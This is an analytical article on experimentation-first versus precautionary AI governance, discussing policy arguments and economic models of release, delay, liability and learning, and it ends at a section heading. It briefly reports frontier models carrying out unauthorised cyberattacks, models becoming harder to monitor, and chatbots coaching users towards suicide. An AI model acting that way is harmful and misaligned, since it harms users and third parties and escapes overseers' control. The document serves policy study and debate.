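# Experimentation-First and Precautionary Approaches to AI Governance

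## The two approaches and what each must assume

Experimentation-first and precautionary approaches are two default rules for governing artificial intelligence (AI). They differ on what a developer should do with a new model that has passed the tests the developer thought to run, when nobody knows everything the model can do or how people will use it. The experimentation-first approach lets the developer put the model to use, watch it, and fix what goes wrong, while the precautionary approach requires the developer to show first that using the model is safe. Releasing a flawed model may hurt people who never agreed to try it, and withholding a useful one keeps people from benefiting from it.

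An experimentation-first approach lets developers build, test and release by default and corrects harms as they appear. A precautionary approach restricts an activity before anyone has proven it harmful, if the possible harm is serious enough. Actual laws mix the two. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst and a prominent advocate of the first approach, acknowledges in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) that there are many hybrids between them. For him, the issue is whether the law starts closer to a red light or a green one.

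Both camps start from uncertainty, so uncertainty alone does not settle the matter. A white paper on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, called for testing before deployment on the grounds that new abilities are hard to predict or understand without intensive testing. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a reply to that paper, the software developer and teacher Jeremy Howard (2023) agreed that the effects are hard to know in advance, writing that "we will not truly understand the impacts of advanced AI until we create it", but he concluded that legislators should not hurry.

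### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Its weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A government that accepts this rule must still choose which measures to take, and a duty to report accidents could satisfy the rule as well as a ban.

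In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply the weak form to the possibility that AI could end human life. They do not claim that this is likely, and they acknowledge that scientists have reached no consensus on the probability. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and they argue that stakes this large oblige states to act under international law, in particular through the right to life. The survey records opinions and does not measure the danger. It can support the claim that the risk deserves attention, which is all the weak form requires, but a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend or forbid.

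In the strong form, the proponent of an activity must prove it safe before starting. Critics usually describe this version. Thierer presents the principle as a rule that holds innovations back until their creators can prove the absence of any theoretical harm, and R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* compares it to treating new algorithms as guilty until proven innocent. Thierer quotes the Wingspread Statement of 1998 as the classic formulation, but the part he quotes is no stronger than Rio. It recommends precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect. Only the next sentence, which he leaves out, puts the burden of proof on the proponent. His criticism therefore fits the strong form much better than the weak one.

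The strong form does have defenders in the AI debate. In *Society Is Not Software*, Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass appeals to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman. He argues that the innovator must carry the burden of proof because breaking a thing is so much easier than putting it back together.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the standard objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*: taken literally, the strong form of the precautionary principle would forbid every option, including inaction. Suppose a regulator demands proof of safety before approving a drug. The demand protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die while they wait, so the demand has not been proven safe either. The principle then prohibits both approving the drug and refusing it. Sunstein argued that people find guidance in the principle only because they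 overlook one set of risks. In a 2018 article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Andrea O'Sullivan and Thierer gave an example of an overlooked risk. They blamed the slow American approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, in the early 1980s for up to 15,000 deaths.

Sunstein's objection defeats the strong form as a general rule. It applies much less to the weak form, since a government can weigh the drawbacks of its own measures and still act under uncertainty. A strong rule confined to catastrophes may also survive, because the losses from acting and from not acting are then far from equal, and Sunstein himself kept a separate principle for catastrophic risks. But regulation can also be irreversible. Howard makes a precautionary argument against one precautionary measure, licences for model development. He fears that they would concentrate power in a few companies, perhaps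 permanently, so he asks legislators to be extremely careful.

### Permissionless innovation and its exceptions

Thierer calls the experimentation-first default permissionless innovation, the view that new technology should need no prior approval unless someone makes a strong case that it would cause serious harm. He relies on the learning curve, in which firms make mistakes, study them, improve their designs and lower their costs. A law that forbids firms from trying a technology also prevents this learning. He adds that regulators acting in advance can err by pursuing hypothetical problems that never arise or by missing problems that no one foresaw. The second error is harder for defenders of precaution to answer, because even a careful and well-staffed regulator cannot write a rule against a failure that nobody has imagined.

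Under this default, Thierer still expects tort suits, class actions, contract law, product recalls and consumer protection agencies to deal with harm when it appears. He makes an exception for potential harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life and limb. He reserves the strictest controls for these cases and considers the precautionary principle the right default for them. He puts autonomous weapons and some police profiling software in this category.

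Thierer's position is thus closer to the weak form than the slogans suggest. As his list is worded, a catastrophic harm could qualify even if it were improbable. He and a weak-form precautionist differ in the evidence they require before acting. Thierer wants critics to prove the risk with a cost-benefit analysis, while the precautionist would act on a credible threat before that proof exists.

O'Sullivan and Thierer wrote that "strong", self-directing AI was still far away, and their case concerned the great majority of applications, such as medical diagnosis, photo search and personal assistants. But by December 2026, the frontier models described in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) were solving complex problems independently and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. One can accept permissionless innovation for photo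 search and still think that such models fall under Thierer's exception.

### Laboratory, company and public

"Let the labs experiment" can refer to laboratory experiments, internal deployment or public deployment. A laboratory experiment tests an AI system in conditions that should keep its effects inside the developer's or researcher's own systems. In internal deployment, the developer's staff use a model for real work, before or without a public release. Public deployment makes the model available to customers or to everyone.

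Each wider stage of use teaches researchers more but puts more people at risk. A laboratory experiment covers the questions that a researcher thought to ask. Internal deployment adds real tasks, which can produce unexpected results. The users are a small group of skilled employees, but a model with access to outside networks may still do damage beyond the company. Public deployment adds purposes and kinds of users that no laboratory can imitate, and people outside the company then bear part of the harm from any error. Littlejohn objects to this last stage. He writes that AI companies call themselves labs, but the laboratory is all of society, "and especially our children". Someone could agree with him without wanting to restrict laboratory research.

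Howard, from the other camp, also distinguishes development from use. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, so developing one cannot be harmful, and the law should govern what people connect it to. He would even require advance safety checks for some connections to sensitive infrastructure, which is precaution at the point of use. His distinction is clear enough for a model stored on a disk. It is much less clear when development already includes use, as in internal deployment, where a model may write a company's software before any customer has seen the model, or in training where the model acts on live computers.

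Many precautionary proposals concern only the later stages. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic, the AI company he heads, has long advocated risk assessments for commercially released models. His newer proposal would have companies assess risks earlier, before they train a new model and again before their own staff use it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The argument that precaution would end research is a serious objection to a ban on training but a very weak one to a test before release.

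### Four premises on each side

For a given activity, the experimentation-first case needs four premises, and the precautionary case has four of its own.

| Experimentation-first | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Developers cannot find important risks and remedies without use | Waiting produces knowledge |
| Errors are small and repairable | Some harm is irreversible |
| Lessons carry over to stronger systems | The cost of delay is bearable |
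| Experimenters bear enough of the cost to stop in time | Rule-makers can tell dangerous experiments from harmless ones |

Each row pairs related claims, and both can be true. For example, using an AI system may reveal some dangers, and studying it during a delay may reveal others.

Thierer defends the need for use with the modest claim that only experience and experimentation reveal *certain* problems. That is hard to deny, but it leaves open which stage of use is necessary. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom Thierer quotes in support, describes a technology being tested repeatedly as it passes through laboratory tests, prototypes and pilot programmes. A regulator could adopt that sequence as a precautionary rule. Howard's version is that people must create advanced AI to understand it, which supports building a model but does not show that the public must have it. To justify early public release,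 an advocate has to identify risks or remedies that appear only after such a release.

Precaution must similarly assume that people will use a delay to do research or write better law. If they do neither, they will know no more when the delay ends than when it began. UA.News reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, so it has assigned people to learn during that delay. Phil Aroneanu, whose advocacy group wants to halt all frontier development, told Associated Press that a pause would let Congress write better law.

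Littlejohn presses hardest on whether errors can be repaired. He recalls an unnamed senior government adviser who wanted to let the technology spread and legislate once problems became apparent, with chatbots that coach users towards suicide as one example. The story comes from an opponent and nobody can check it, but the example is a fair test of the premise that errors will be small and repairable. A law passed after a death may protect later users, but it does nothing for the person who died, while the developer keeps the revenue and learns from the error. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The premise therefore has to be true for the people who suffer the error, and an average over all users can hide them.

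The precautionary approach assumes that some harm is irreversible, meaning that the damage continues or nobody can repair it after the activity stops. This is easy to accept, but it does not justify prior restraint by itself, since cars, medicines and ladders kill people and few would ban them. Irreversible harm becomes a reason for prior restraint when it is also large, or when the people at risk cannot avoid it. Precautionists therefore need to show that the harm from frontier models meets at least one of these conditions.

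The premise that lessons carry over to stronger systems matters most to iterative deployment, in which a company releases systems in steps and uses what it observes to make the next one safer. OpenAI has defended this practice by arguing that progress is continuous enough for each step to prepare for the next. If progress is less continuous than that, a release would still teach developers about the system they released, but the claim that learning from small accidents prevents larger ones later would lose its support. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI itself now reports that models have become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. This is a worry for precaution as well, because a regulator who bases rules on tests of today's models also relies on lessons carrying over to stronger ones.

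The harm from delay depends on how long it lasts and what the technology would have done. O'Sullivan and Thierer cite a model from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, in which a 5 per cent regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25 per cent delay leads to 112,400. They also claim that such cars could cut road deaths by up to 90 per cent. The size of the loss depends on the cars being that much safer, which a cautious regulator wants somebody to demonstrate. Delay can also give rivals an advantage. Amodei rejects a stop to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That risk would be a much stronger objection to a permanent national ban than to six weeks of extra safety work.

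Advocates of the experimentation-first approach mostly rely on liability to make experimenters stop in time. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported the view of David Sacks, the former czar, that product liability should keep AI in check in place of an approval regime. In principle, a developer that must pay for the damage it causes will hold back a release whose expected damages exceed its profit. The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, when victims cannot trace the cause, or when new models arrive faster than court judgments.

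The advocates also disagree on who should pay. Under Sacks's approach, product liability falls on the maker. Howard argues that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not be responsible for what someone else does with it, and O'Sullivan and Thierer recommend wider immunity for intermediaries when third parties cause the harm. But the premise concerns the experimenter's own costs, and immunity removes the incentive the premise depends on.

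The critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the race for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst outcomes. Amodei replies, in effect, that rivalry can also raise standards. His evidence is his own account of hiring, in which recruits chose Anthropic for particular safety practices and other companies then took an interest in those practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company which races in order to set an example also speeds up everybody else. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and, NDTV Profit reports, described a "real competitive cost" and no way of knowing whether its rivals kept comparable standards. So a developer can stop while competitors carry on, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and the premise requires that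 developers will keep accepting that disadvantage.

The last premise of the precautionary approach is hard for governments to meet. Thierer considers the principle too vague for innovators to know what they may do, and Howard warns that licensed companies could capture the licensing board. Even a numerical threshold is disputed. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objects to a computation threshold because it could burden small developers as well as frontier laboratories. But under either approach, someone has to separate dangerous experiments from harmless ones. Without a public rule, that decision falls to the developer, who knows the model better than a regulator would but has a financial interest in the answer.

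### Positions in early December 2026

By early December 2026, companies that had defended learning by release were asking for limits. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Chief executive Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for continuing to build while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The same day, Amodei asked for legislation and a slower pace, though not a halt. The main difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las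 personas*, is whether the laboratories decide by agreement or the law decides. Sacks, who had said in September that the fears were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), opposed Amodei's legislative plan. President Trump also opposed broad restrictions and preferred the industry to police itself under a voluntary accord that he and six technology executives had signed in September. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Aroneanu's group, Irreplaceable, wanted a halt to all frontier development. Democrats were about to take control of Congress and were circulating bills on independent evaluation and incident reporting, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

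## Formal models: when learning by use beats waiting

Economists have long studied whether to release a technology now or wait for better evidence. They worked on the same question for wilderness in the 1970s and have applied it to AI since 2023. A reader can change one premise of their models at a time, such as whether harm stops once a company withdraws its product, and see whether the best policy changes. The models can't show how dangerous a particular AI system is.

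### Option value

In 1974 the American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should build on wilderness that it can never restore. Nobody knows at first how much the wilderness is worth, but society will learn more over time. Building now is a permanent mistake if the wilderness turns out to be precious, while a society that waits can still build if it turns out to be worth little. Economists call the worth of keeping that choice open "option value". The French economist Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year.

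The argument for waiting depends on two conditions. Harm must be hard to undo, since otherwise society could build, look at the result and restore the land if necessary. Society must also learn more during the delay, as the precautionary approach assumes.

Whether greater scientific uncertainty justifies stricter early measures depends partly on people's preferences. The Lancaster University economist Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, describes a 2000 study by Christian Gollier and colleagues of actions that permanently raise future risk. The study found that greater uncertainty justifies stricter early measures only under certain conditions. One is that people's tendency to save against an uncertain future is at least twice as strong as their dislike of risk.

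### A worked example

Suppose society could use a new AI model for two periods. Full use brings a net gain of 10 a period if the model is harmless and a net loss of 30 a period if it is harmful. The probability that it is harmless is 0.8. Even slight use in the first period reveals whether the model is harmful before the second begins. Gains and losses in the second period count as much as those in the first.

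When people don't know whether the model is harmful, one period of full use has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Once they know, they use the model only if it is harmless, so the second period has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The table compares four policies under two assumptions about harm. In the middle column, withdrawing the model ends the harm. In the last column, any harm from the first period recurs in the second whatever anyone does, as might happen if criminals had kept copies of the model.

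| Policy in the first period | Harm stops on withdrawal | First-period harm recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 8 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 |
| Trial at 10 per cent of full use | 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 | 0.2 + 8 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.6 |
| Waiting, with conclusive laboratory research | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Waiting, without learning | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Full release is the best policy when harm stops on withdrawal, but a poor one when harm recurs. Waiting without learning is the worst policy in both columns, so even when harm recurs, it does worse than immediate release. Conclusive research raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8, an option value of 6.

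In the middle column, full release and the trial both reveal everything, so full release beats the trial only because the first period is worth 2 on average and the trial yields only a tenth of that. If the probability of harm were 0.3, the first period would lose 2 on average, and full release would be worth 5, the trial 6.8 and waiting for conclusive research 7. An advocate of full release therefore needs either a favourable estimate of the risk or a reason why a small trial would miss something.

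Laboratory research is rarely conclusive. If researchers catch only half of all harmful models and society releases the rest, waiting is worth 5. When harm recurs, that is better than full release (4) but well below the trial (7.6). Researchers would have to catch more than 93 per cent of harmful models for waiting to beat the trial. The comparison strongly favours a small trial, but it rests on the assumption that the trial reveals everything.

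### When only use reveals the harm

Advocates of early release can reply that wide use reveals harms that a trial would miss. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) builds a two-period model on that assumption. A planner, an imaginary government that counts everyone's gains and losses, chooses how widely people adopt AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the planner's chance of discovering the harm rises in proportion to adoption, from 10% at a tenth of full adoption to 100% at full adoption. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that AI is safe.

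When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from use favours faster adoption. In the worked example, a planner who could learn nothing would refuse AI whenever the probability of harm exceeded 25 per cent, because the average loss would then exceed the average gain. A planner who learns from use would accept a probability of up to 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, for instance, this planner adopts AI fully and accepts an average loss of 2 in the first period to find out whether it is harmful, because the average gain in the second period is 7.

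When adoption is irreversible, wider use reveals more but also makes more damage permanent, so the best choice may be partial adoption. At the original 20 per cent probability of harm, the best first step under Gans's rule is two-thirds of full adoption, which is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for full adoption and 2.7 for a one-tenth trial.

Gans compares each situation with one in which the planner cannot learn at all. He calls a planner optimistic if AI looks beneficial given the planner's current beliefs, and pessimistic if it does not.

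| Source of knowledge | Effect on first adoption if reversible | Effect on first adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use by the public | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
| Laboratory research | None | Slower for an optimist, none for a pessimist |

In the bottom row, laboratory research is never a reason to hurry. The top row also gives some support to precaution, because an optimist who learns through use should still hold back when adoption is irreversible.

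Gans's detection rule is a simplifying assumption, and he offers no data for it. For many harms it is probably too pessimistic about trials. A fault that injures one user in a thousand would injure about ten people on average in a trial with 10,000 users, even if they were a tiny part of the population. Other harms do depend on scale, and Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks innocuous in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly once a company deploys it. He also notes that generative AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder but give them new ways to learn over the longer term, so studying only the immediate effect could delay a beneficial product. He expects laboratory research to work better where the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs, medical treatments and building codes.

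In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. This advice fits the worked example better than it fits his own model. If a trial at one-tenth scale finds harm only one time in ten, it is worth 2.8, even if withdrawal stops the harm, while full release is worth 10. Small experiments are therefore a good policy only if they reveal much more than their size suggests.

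Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or fully irreversible. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies the case in between, where a regulator learns the side effects of an activity only after it begins and can undo it only at a cost. The paper works out when the regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision.

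### When knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion from the opposite assumption about learning. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

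In this model the passing of time reveals the risk, at a speed that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely in the planner's eyes. The planner moves a sector to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected lasting loss:

gain now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. As μ falls, more sectors pass the test, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is therefore gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later.

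Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial disaster probability of 20 per cent, an expected arrival time of 20 years and a 50 per cent chance that a sector cannot switch back. A disaster costs between one and five times the sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the disaster probability has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

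Society should adopt a technology that improves faster more slowly if a disaster would cost more than the technology produces. The model assumes that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement also makes the potential loss grow faster. A short delay also sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

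The 60-year figure is fragile because a small change in the discount rate or the technology's growth rate can greatly alter the recommended delay. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future gains and losses at 4 per cent a year. They value a permanent loss that grows with the technology by dividing the yearly loss by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. If the technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, the gap is 1.4 percentage points, so one unit of net yearly damage counts as about 71. At 3.8 per cent growth, the gap is 0.2 points and the same unit counts as 500. The direction of the result is more credible than the number of years, and the economists ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

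The most disputable assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for a cyberattack that researchers can stage on their own computers, but much less so for the effect of chatbots on a generation of schoolchildren. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could either raise the risk or teach people about it, and that trying the technology in a few sectors might then be worthwhile. Faster adoption can also become optimal, they note, if regulation prevents misuse.

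They therefore disagree with Gans about facts that neither model contains. Gans's planner learns by letting people use AI, while theirs learns by letting time pass. Neither model describes a pause in which nobody does research.

### When somebody else bears the loss

A planner counts every gain and loss, but a laboratory may decide with only some of them in view. Suppose that in the worked example the laboratory keeps all the gain and bears only a share *s* of the loss, while outsiders bear the rest. The outsiders' part is the externality. With recurring harm, the three policies that lead to knowledge have these values for the laboratory:

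- Full release is worth 16 − 12*s*. The expected gain is 8 in each of two periods, and the expected loss, of which the laboratory bears its share, is 6 in each.
- The 10 per cent trial is worth 8.8 − 1.2*s*.
- Waiting for conclusive research is worth 8.

The three options are worth the same to a laboratory when *s*, the share of the loss it bears, is two-thirds. Below that share, it prefers full release. A laboratory that bears half of the loss values full release at 10, the trial at 8.2 and waiting at 8, the same values that society assigns when harm stops on withdrawal. Here, however, full release is worth 4 to society, the trial 7.6 and waiting 8. Telling the laboratory more about the risk would not change its decision, because it already has the probabilities right and is choosing sensibly given the share of the loss it bears.

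A law that made the laboratory pay for all the harm would set *s* to one, and would remove the conflict if the laboratory could pay. If the model is harmful, full release causes a loss of 60 over the two periods. A laboratory that can pay at most 39 before going bankrupt values full release at 16 − 0.2 × 39 = 8.2, slightly more than waiting, so it releases the model even though it is liable for all the harm.

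Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) analyse this problem in more detail in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, a single developer chooses how novel an algorithm to build, and the more novel it is, the harder its side effects on society are to predict. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone at once or first test it on a tiny group of people, which reveals the side effects completely. The developer counts only the harm it suffers as a member of the public, whereas a planner counts the harm to the whole population.

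When uncertainty is low, the developer and the planner would both release the algorithm at once, and when it is very high, both would test it first. Between those levels, the developer would release it and the planner would test it. With a million users, the planner starts to test at a level of uncertainty about a million times lower than the developer does. Once an algorithm is known to be harmful, it still earns licence fees in this model, so the developer may keep selling it when the planner would withdraw it.

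Guerreiro and colleagues then compare remedies:

- **Prior approval alone fails.** The regulator can block a bad release, but the developer still chooses an algorithm that is too novel.
- **Mandatory testing alone fails** for the same reason.
- **Full liability works by itself.** A developer that must pay for all the harm chooses the same novelty, testing and release as the planner.
- **Capped liability works only in part.** If the developer never pays more than its revenue, it will withdraw a product that has proved harmful, but it will still build something too novel and may skip the test.
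- **Capped liability with mandatory testing works** whenever testing is worth its cost. It is wasteful for products that society should release immediately.

When testing is available, the planner may even prefer a more novel algorithm than the unregulated developer would build. The planner can accept the greater risk because it tests more often and withdraws algorithms more readily. Precaution at the release stage can therefore allow more ambitious research, contrary to the common objection that it stifles innovation.

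These results depend on a tiny test revealing every effect on society. Guerreiro and colleagues mention a version in which knowledge grows with the number of testers, but they do not solve it. They also concede that the side effects would be hard to measure. For harms that appear only at scale, a mandatory test might certify a product as safe before anyone could have noticed the problem.

Liability can also discourage firms from looking for harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, describe a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might cause. The regulator cannot investigate until the product is on the market, and it can impose a fine only with proof of harm. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows the product while the harm is unknown, so the firm has no reason to investigate,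 since finding evidence would only expose it to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is, but the firm still has no reason to investigate because the fine would then take all its profit.

Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a government that wants firms to investigate whether their products are harmful must accept some imperfect decisions after release. It might allow bans without proof even when the expected harm is small, or limit fines when the expected harm is large. They focus on products that a firm cannot easily modify after finding the harm, such as asbestos and lead paint. An AI company can sometimes retrain or restrict a model after finding a fault, so it has more reason to look for faults.

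In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms ignore part of the damage from a disaster and so adopt the new technology too early. A tax on its use, equal to the expected damage that the firm ignores, would correct this, but the government must know that damage for each sector. A single tax rate delays adoption everywhere without changing the order in which sectors adopt, so it fails if the most dangerous uses are also profitable, as disinformation may be for a social media platform. Alternatively, the government can let low-damage sectors choose freely and bar the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually refers to supervised tests of individual products. They prove that some version of it is better than no regulation.

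### When the firm misses part of the benefit

The model so far assumes that the laboratory keeps the whole gain, but real inventors often do not. A company that sells a vaccine earns nothing from the people who stay healthy because their neighbours took it. If the company must pay for all the harm while others get much of the benefit, it may abandon a product that society needs.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study this problem with two phases of learning. Before release, a firm runs costly tests until the evidence is bad enough to abandon the product or good enough to release it. After release, evidence keeps arriving, perhaps at a different speed, and the product should leave the market if the evidence becomes bad enough. Without regulation, the firm would release the product without testing and never withdraw it, because the firm earns the same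 whether the product is good or bad.

The best remedy depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If it doesn't benefit them, making the firm liable for all the harm is enough. If the benefit is small, the regulator should set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal and also use liability. Without liability, the firm would test doubtful products for too long, because it would profit from a success but escape the loss from a failure. If the benefit to others is large, the firm tests too little, so the regulator should lift liability and make both approval and withdrawal more lenient. Henry and colleagues place most consumer products at the low end of this scale, aircraft in the middle and drugs at the high end. They argue that a vaccine against a new disease such as COVID-19 deserves early approval and protection from lawsuits.

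Advocates of the experimentation-first approach could apply this to AI, since a model that helps to cure a disease benefits many people who never pay its developer. But Henry and colleagues drop liability only where an agency approves the product and can order its withdrawal. Immunity without such an agency would leave the firm with no reason to test, yet some advocates of permissionless innovation come close to requesting it. In their model, Henry and colleagues also treat withdrawal as ending the loss, so the case for lenient approval is weaker where harm continues afterwards.

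### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can block a harmless product or allow a harmful one. Kaivanto argues that the weak precautionary principle and a weak "innovation principle" are compatible, because each requires the regulator to count the cost of both mistakes. His method comes from signal detection theory, a statistical theory of decisions based on noisy evidence. The regulator should block a product when the following holds:

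strength of evidence > (probability harmless ÷ probability harmful) × (cost of wrongly blocking ÷ cost of wrongly allowing)

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the test results are if the product is harmful than if it is harmless. A value of one means the results are equally likely either way.

In a single period of the worked example, wrongly blocking the product causes a loss of 10 and wrongly allowing it causes a loss of 30, so the threshold is (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (10 ÷ 30), or about 1.3. A regulator with no test results should allow the product, but fairly weak evidence of harm is enough to block it. If the harm recurs and a delay of one period will settle the question, the loss from wrongly blocking is still 10, but the loss from wrongly allowing rises to 60. The threshold falls to about 0.7, and the regulator should wait unless the tests point towards safety. The rule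 is the same, but the change in losses has moved the burden of proof to the developer.

Kaivanto describes three outcomes. If wrongly allowing the product would be far worse than wrongly blocking it, no realistic test result could change the decision, and the regulator should block it at once. He identifies this red light with the weak precautionary principle. If wrongly blocking the product would be far worse, the regulator should give a green light, also without further tests. Between these extremes is an amber zone, in which the regulator should wait and monitor. Better science widens this zone. If tests are uninformative or the public does not trust them, even a slight difference in how bad the two errors are leads to red or green. Kaivanto thinks lost trust in science can polarise people in this way even when they apply the same rule.

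The regulator must also specify the measure, since a ban and a limit on users have different drawbacks. Kaivanto counts the harm that a precaution itself causes. For example, some substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were toxic in animal tests, and others were so expensive that they slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. A ban on an AI product could similarly push people towards a less safe alternative, and the regulator should count that harm too.

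This method suits an AI tool with a known purpose, such as reading medical scans. Kaivanto doubts that it works for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses, let alone estimate the harm from wrongly allowing each one. He also expects interest groups to contest the figures. His working paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, clarifies what the two sides should be arguing about, but for frontier models it cannot supply the figures needed to settle the argument.

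### What the models leave out

The models by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman leave out competition between AI developers, and those by Guerreiro and colleagues and by Henry and colleagues study a single firm. In the worked example, waiting is worth 8 because the market is still available in the second period. A laboratory that expects a competitor to take the market in the meantime may value waiting at close to zero. It would then prefer a full release worth 4 even if it had to pay for every loss, so liability alone could not make it wait.

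Figueroa and colleagues do include competition, in a contest where one firm wins the whole market. Each firm investigates harm less than a monopolist would, because the effort weakens its position. Total investigation may still rise, since several firms are looking and one discovery is enough. A rise is more likely when luck largely decides the winner. When the winner is easier to predict, competition reduces total investigation and leaves more of it to the regulator. The AI industry could fit either case, so the model does not settle whether rivalry makes AI developers collectively less careful.

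**Unknown probabilities.** The worked example assumes that everyone knows the probability of harm is 20 per cent. With recurring harm and conclusive research, waiting beats full release only if that probability exceeds one in seven. At 10 per cent, full release is worth 12 and waiting 9, while at 20 per cent they are worth 4 and 8. Acemoglu and Lensman based their own 20 per cent on a survey in which the median expert put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 10 per cent, which they doubled to cover lesser misuses. That is reasonable for an illustration, but in the worked example the same doubling changes which policy is best. A government that relies on such a calculation needs to know whether a change of this size would alter the result.

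The models also specify the harm in advance, leaving uncertain only whether it will occur or how large it will be. A regulator who does not know what to look for may not recognise the signal. In Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's, AI looks safer after a period without observed harm. But if a harm takes ten years to appear, two years without it provide very little evidence about whether it will occur.

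Averaging losses ignores whether people can recover from them. A one-in-five chance of losing 30 and a one-in-5,000 chance of losing 30,000 both have an expected loss of 6, so a planner who only averages treats them alike. But people can recover from a loss of 30, withdraw the product and apply what they learned, whereas a large enough loss may leave nobody able to do so. Guerreiro and colleagues also add everyone's welfare together and assume that transfers of money could produce any division of it, which cannot be true when the harm is death.

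Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society is indifferent between a gamble and a certain payoff equal to its average, and note that this assumption matters a great deal for extreme risks. They cite a 2023 model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small probability of causing human extinction. In that model, whether people should use AI depends heavily on how much they dislike risk and on whether the well-being they gain from extra consumption has a limit.

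## Whether lessons from today's systems carry over to stronger ones

The formal models treat AI as a single technology, so once society learns whether AI is harmful, the answer never changes. But developers replace their systems with stronger ones, often within months, and a lesson from one system is much less useful if its successor behaves differently.

### The continuity argument

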